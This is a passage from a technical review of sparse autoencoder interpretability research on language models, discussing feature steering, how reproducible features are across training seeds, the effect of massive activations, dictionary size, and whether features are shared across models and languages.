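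Steering has a related bias towards features that promote words. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that steering works much better when the tokens a feature promotes match its effect on the generated text. Features that only fire on those tokens are relatively ineffective, even when they seem relevant to the concept. So the features that best detect a concept aren't necessarily the best ones for steering.

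Promoting one word, such as "Wait" in Lin and colleagues' example, may cause a large change in behaviour because a model continues from what it has just written. The antonym swap is harder to explain this way because the same features led to different words in three languages. To test other features, researchers could block the promoted words during steering and see whether the behaviour still appears.

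## Whether the same features appear in other training runs, models and languages

Most of the findings so far come from dictionaries that researchers trained only once. If a "Robert" feature reflects something real in GPT-2, a second SAE trained on the same vectors should also learn it, and so should a larger dictionary or one trained on different text. Other models might have a similar feature, and features for ideas such as "plural" or "past tense" might activate on text in many languages. Researchers have tested these possibilities separately, with very different results.

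### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE's weights start at random values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Paulo and Belrose then looked for the best one-to-one pairing of features, much as SAE Match does between layers, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

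Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs from different training runs on a Pythia model shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some had good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 on detection, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. So an abstract feature missing from one SAE might still appear in an SAE from another training run at the same layer.

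Agreement was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, even when the two had similar numbers of active features.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every GemmaScope SAE started from the same seed. They think the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers probably depend on this. If directions barely move during training, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect, two SAEs could end up similar partly because they share a seed. But the seed can't fully explain the matches, since almost no matched pairs in Gemma's first layers had the same meaning.

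### Which features come back

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how likely each individual feature is to reappear. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. They took one SAE and searched the others for features with similar decoder directions:

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match / 95

Two features again count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The researchers call a feature stable if its match rate is 95% or more and unstable if it is 5% or less. Roughly half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable.

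Stable features tended to be broader. The table shows how often certain words appeared in the features' labels, leaving out labels with low detection scores.

| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

One unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tor", while one stable feature fires on descriptions of characters in stories or films. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable groups with 88% accuracy.

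Frequency may explain much of this. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Deleting stable features also harmed the reconstruction much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. If a feature contributes little to the reconstruction, its exact direction has little effect on the training loss, so it can differ between runs. Researchers could test whether breadth itself matters by comparing spelling features and theme features that fire equally often.

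Stability also changes with depth. These figures are for dictionaries of 16,384 features.

| Model | Layers | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4, 7, 10 | 21.9%, 8.0%, 3.1% | 33.9%, 44.7%, 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4, 7, 10 | 13.6%, 6.2%, 6.4% | 42.1%, 51.3%, 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7, 12, 18 | 4.2%, 1.3%, 0.5% | 65.3%, 56.3%, 68.1% |

Some of the spelling features that researchers find in early layers would not appear in another training run, which makes individual examples from early layers less reliable than examples from later ones. The trend towards broader features would remain, because the features that replaced the missing ones would probably also be about spelling.

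Instability may also explain why some features seem to vanish from one layer to the next. In GPT-2 Small, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. But Balcells and colleagues found the highest turnover in that model's later layers, where the fewest features are unstable, so instability can't explain the turnover there.

### The same subspace with different features

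Unstable features rarely reappear in another SAE, but the subspace they span in one SAE closely approximates the subspace they span in another. They also occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable features.

For example, suppose a model stores information about how words begin in a single plane. One SAE might learn three features in that plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another might learn three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every vector in the plane without negative activations. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match.

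The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows a crowded subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers don't claim it causes all the instability in real models.

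If early layers store spelling this way, there may be no definite answer to whether layer 4 has a feature for "Tor". In every run, the model could represent how words begin while the SAE divides that information differently. Counts of surface features would then partly reflect arbitrary choices made during training.

The researchers pooled features from many SAEs trained in separate runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its labels scored slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82). Dictionaries built this way at several depths would be a better basis for comparing layers than dictionaries from single training runs.

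### A few very large activations

Another cause of some instability is "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and on a few tokens, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models that produce them, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Massive activations give attention a default target when no other token is relevant. In the middle layers, they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

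An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. For example, if a vector has length 100 along PC1, one feature pointing exactly along PC1 can reconstruct it with an activation of 100. So can two features that point 60° to either side of PC1, each with an activation of 100, because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. A TopK SAE has the same loss in both cases, and there are infinitely many such pairs, so different seeds can lead to different pairs.

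These features also look far more important than they are, because deleting one of the pair leaves a sideways error of about 87. An error that large can badly disrupt the model even if the feature has no useful meaning of its own.

Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting each one increased the model's prediction error. They then checked how many of the top 50 had a match in an SAE trained from another seed. To remove the distortion, they used a method called PC1 bypass:

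SAE input = x − (v · x)v

final output = SAE output + (v · x)v

Here x is the activation vector minus the average activation, and v is the unit vector along PC1. The SAE never has to reconstruct the component of x along PC1, but the language model still receives it.

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | All features shared, standard | All features shared, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
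| GPT-2 Small | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

Bypass greatly increases sharing among the top features, but outside Qwen it hardly changes the rate for the whole dictionary. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, it raised sharing among the top 50 features from 38% to 84%.

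A simpler remedy for an existing SAE is to leave the features that overlap with PC1 out of the ranking. This worked about as well as bypass and excluded less than 4% of features. Another is to add a penalty on the size of activations, which raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6% to 95% in a TopK SAE for GPT-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the example above, the two-feature solution has a total activation of 200 instead of 100, so the penalty favours the single feature. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs, which have such a penalty, agree more across seeds.

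The distortion varies greatly with depth, as this separate experiment on the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B shows.

| Layer | Variance along PC1 | Top 50 shared: standard, bypass | All features shared: standard, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 14%, 68% | 30%, 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 8%, 92% | 63%, 62% |
| 23 | 11% | 96%, 92% | 65%, 64% |

Bypass didn't help at the last layer, where PC1 accounts for little of the variance. It also left most layer 3 features unshared, so massive activations don't explain why early dictionaries agree less as a whole.

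### Which earlier results this changes

The results most in doubt are lists of a dictionary's most important features, especially from TopK SAEs on strongly affected models. Paulo and Belrose's figures of 42% and 30% cover whole dictionaries, where bypass makes little difference, and describe MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. The features that rebuild PC1 are also too few to account for most unstable features. The GPT-2 dictionary had only about 65 of them, and doubling its size barely changed that number.

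Over all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility (0.11 to 0.19), which is consistent with the finding that stable features matter more for reconstruction and prediction. The reversal they report mainly affects the top 150 or so features.

Crosscoders have the same problem. In crosscoders covering layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised sharing among the top 50 features from about 3% to 93%. Many of the deletion experiments described earlier used Gemma 2, whose most important features were already reproducible, so this finding gives less reason to doubt them.

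Massive activations also affect comparisons of reconstruction quality at different depths. An SAE can reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly and still reconstruct the rest of the activation poorly. In the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the share of variance left unexplained is about 25% higher at layer 12 when PC1 is excluded, but only 4% to 6% higher at layers 6 and 22. Many of the SAE tests in earlier sections used layer 12.

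### Larger dictionaries and different training text

Even if training were repeatable, the features could depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They found evidence against both completeness and indivisibility.

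Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by inserting features from a larger one, a method called stitching. Some of the inserted features could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed.

To test whether features divide further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Features from a large dictionary were often combinations of features like those in a smaller one. For example, a feature for "Robert" in talk about families might be the sum of a "Robert" direction and a family-ties direction. A large dictionary could therefore have one narrow feature where a small one has two, one of them quite general. The researchers suggest choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. When comparing abstraction across layers,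 the safest approach would be to use several sizes at every layer and check whether the trend holds for each size.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, expect large enough dictionaries to converge to a fixed set of atomic features, provided that enough features are active. The seed experiments give mixed evidence. In one study of Pythia-160M, agreement between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, quadrupling the dictionary size cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Both studies found that allowing more active features reduced agreement between TopK SAEs, at least when dictionary size was fixed.

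More training text reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. At layer 7 of GPT-2, that share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Changing the source of the text also changes many of the features, as Peng and colleagues found in embedding models. Different SAE families can also give conflicting results about what the same feature does, as they did in the deletion tests.

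### Comparing different models

Decoder directions from two language models aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how features are arranged relative to one another. Earlier work had found, for example, that features for the months are arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

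They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activation correlated with it most. They then discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose features shared no keyword among their five strongest tokens. In the main analysis, each feature could belong to only one pair.

They then scored the arrangement in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis finds directions in the two spaces along which the paired features are most correlated, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis checks whether the distances between features fall in the same order in both models. Suppose "Robert" and "Henry" are 1 unit apart in one model, while "brother" is 3 units from "Robert" and 3.5 from "Henry". If the same distances in another model are 2, 5 and 6, their order is the same,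 so the score is 1, the maximum. For both measures, the baseline is the average score when the features are paired at random.

Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and notable similarity within groups of related features, such as those for emotions. This suggests that different models organise concepts in similar ways, even when their SAEs don't find exactly the same features.

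The filtering limits what the scores can show about abstract features. A feature for family conflict might fire most strongly on "brother" and "quarrel" in one model and on "mother" and "argued" in another. The filter would discard this pair, even though both features could represent the same theme. The scores also cover only the pairs that remain, so they don't measure what share of a dictionary's features have counterparts in the other model.

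The main comparisons were also between closely related models, including two sizes of Pythia, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 and 3.1, all with at most 9 billion parameters. The method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so it is hard to apply to models from different companies. High scores within a family are weaker evidence of universal features than similar scores between unrelated models would be.

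### Grammar in 23 languages

Comparing languages is a stricter test of abstraction, because a feature that works in Turkish, Hebrew and French can't depend on spelling. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. They studied 23 languages in two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Aya 23 was designed for all 23 languages.

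For each concept and language, they trained a classifier on the vectors from layer 16, halfway through the model. They then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate which features influenced each classifier most. They kept the top 32 features for each language and measured the overlap between languages:

overlap = features on both lists / features on either list

The highest overlaps between languages in the study were about 49%, and they were similar in the two models. An overlap of 49% means that two languages have 21 of their 32 features in common, out of 43 distinct features between them. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The features for different concepts overlapped by only 14% on average, so the features shared across languages aren't just ones that are active in every sentence.

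Deleting all the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama 3 classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small set of features carries most of the information the classifiers use. But this doesn't show that Llama 3 uses the features when it generates text, because a classifier can rely on information that the model doesn't use.

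Researchers changed single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn the present tense into the past, for example, usually without affecting other grammatical concepts. For some concepts, one feature often wasn't enough. The researchers also had to tune the feature's strength for each concept and language, often setting it beyond its natural range, and some outputs were nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had much less effect on the translations.

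These are good examples of features that still activate when text is translated, and they cover more languages than the antonym experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku did. But they don't show how such features vary with depth, because the researchers studied only one layer, which they chose partly because they expected to find abstract features there.

### Where shared features appear

Andrylie and colleagues compared layers when they looked for language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. They also counted features that were active in several of their 15 languages. Features for one to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers.

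They take this as support for a common account of multilingual models, in which early layers convert text into a form that doesn't depend on language, middle layers process it, and late layers convert it back. The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this account of the late layers but not of the early layers, where features were also mostly specific to one language.

The filter could explain the difference, because it kept only features that fire very often in some language. A surface feature, such as one for commas, would easily pass the filter and fire in most of the 15 languages. Firing in many languages is therefore good evidence that a feature is abstract only when those languages express the concept in different ways, as they do with plurals and tenses. Researchers could find out where such features appear by repeating the grammar experiment at every layer.
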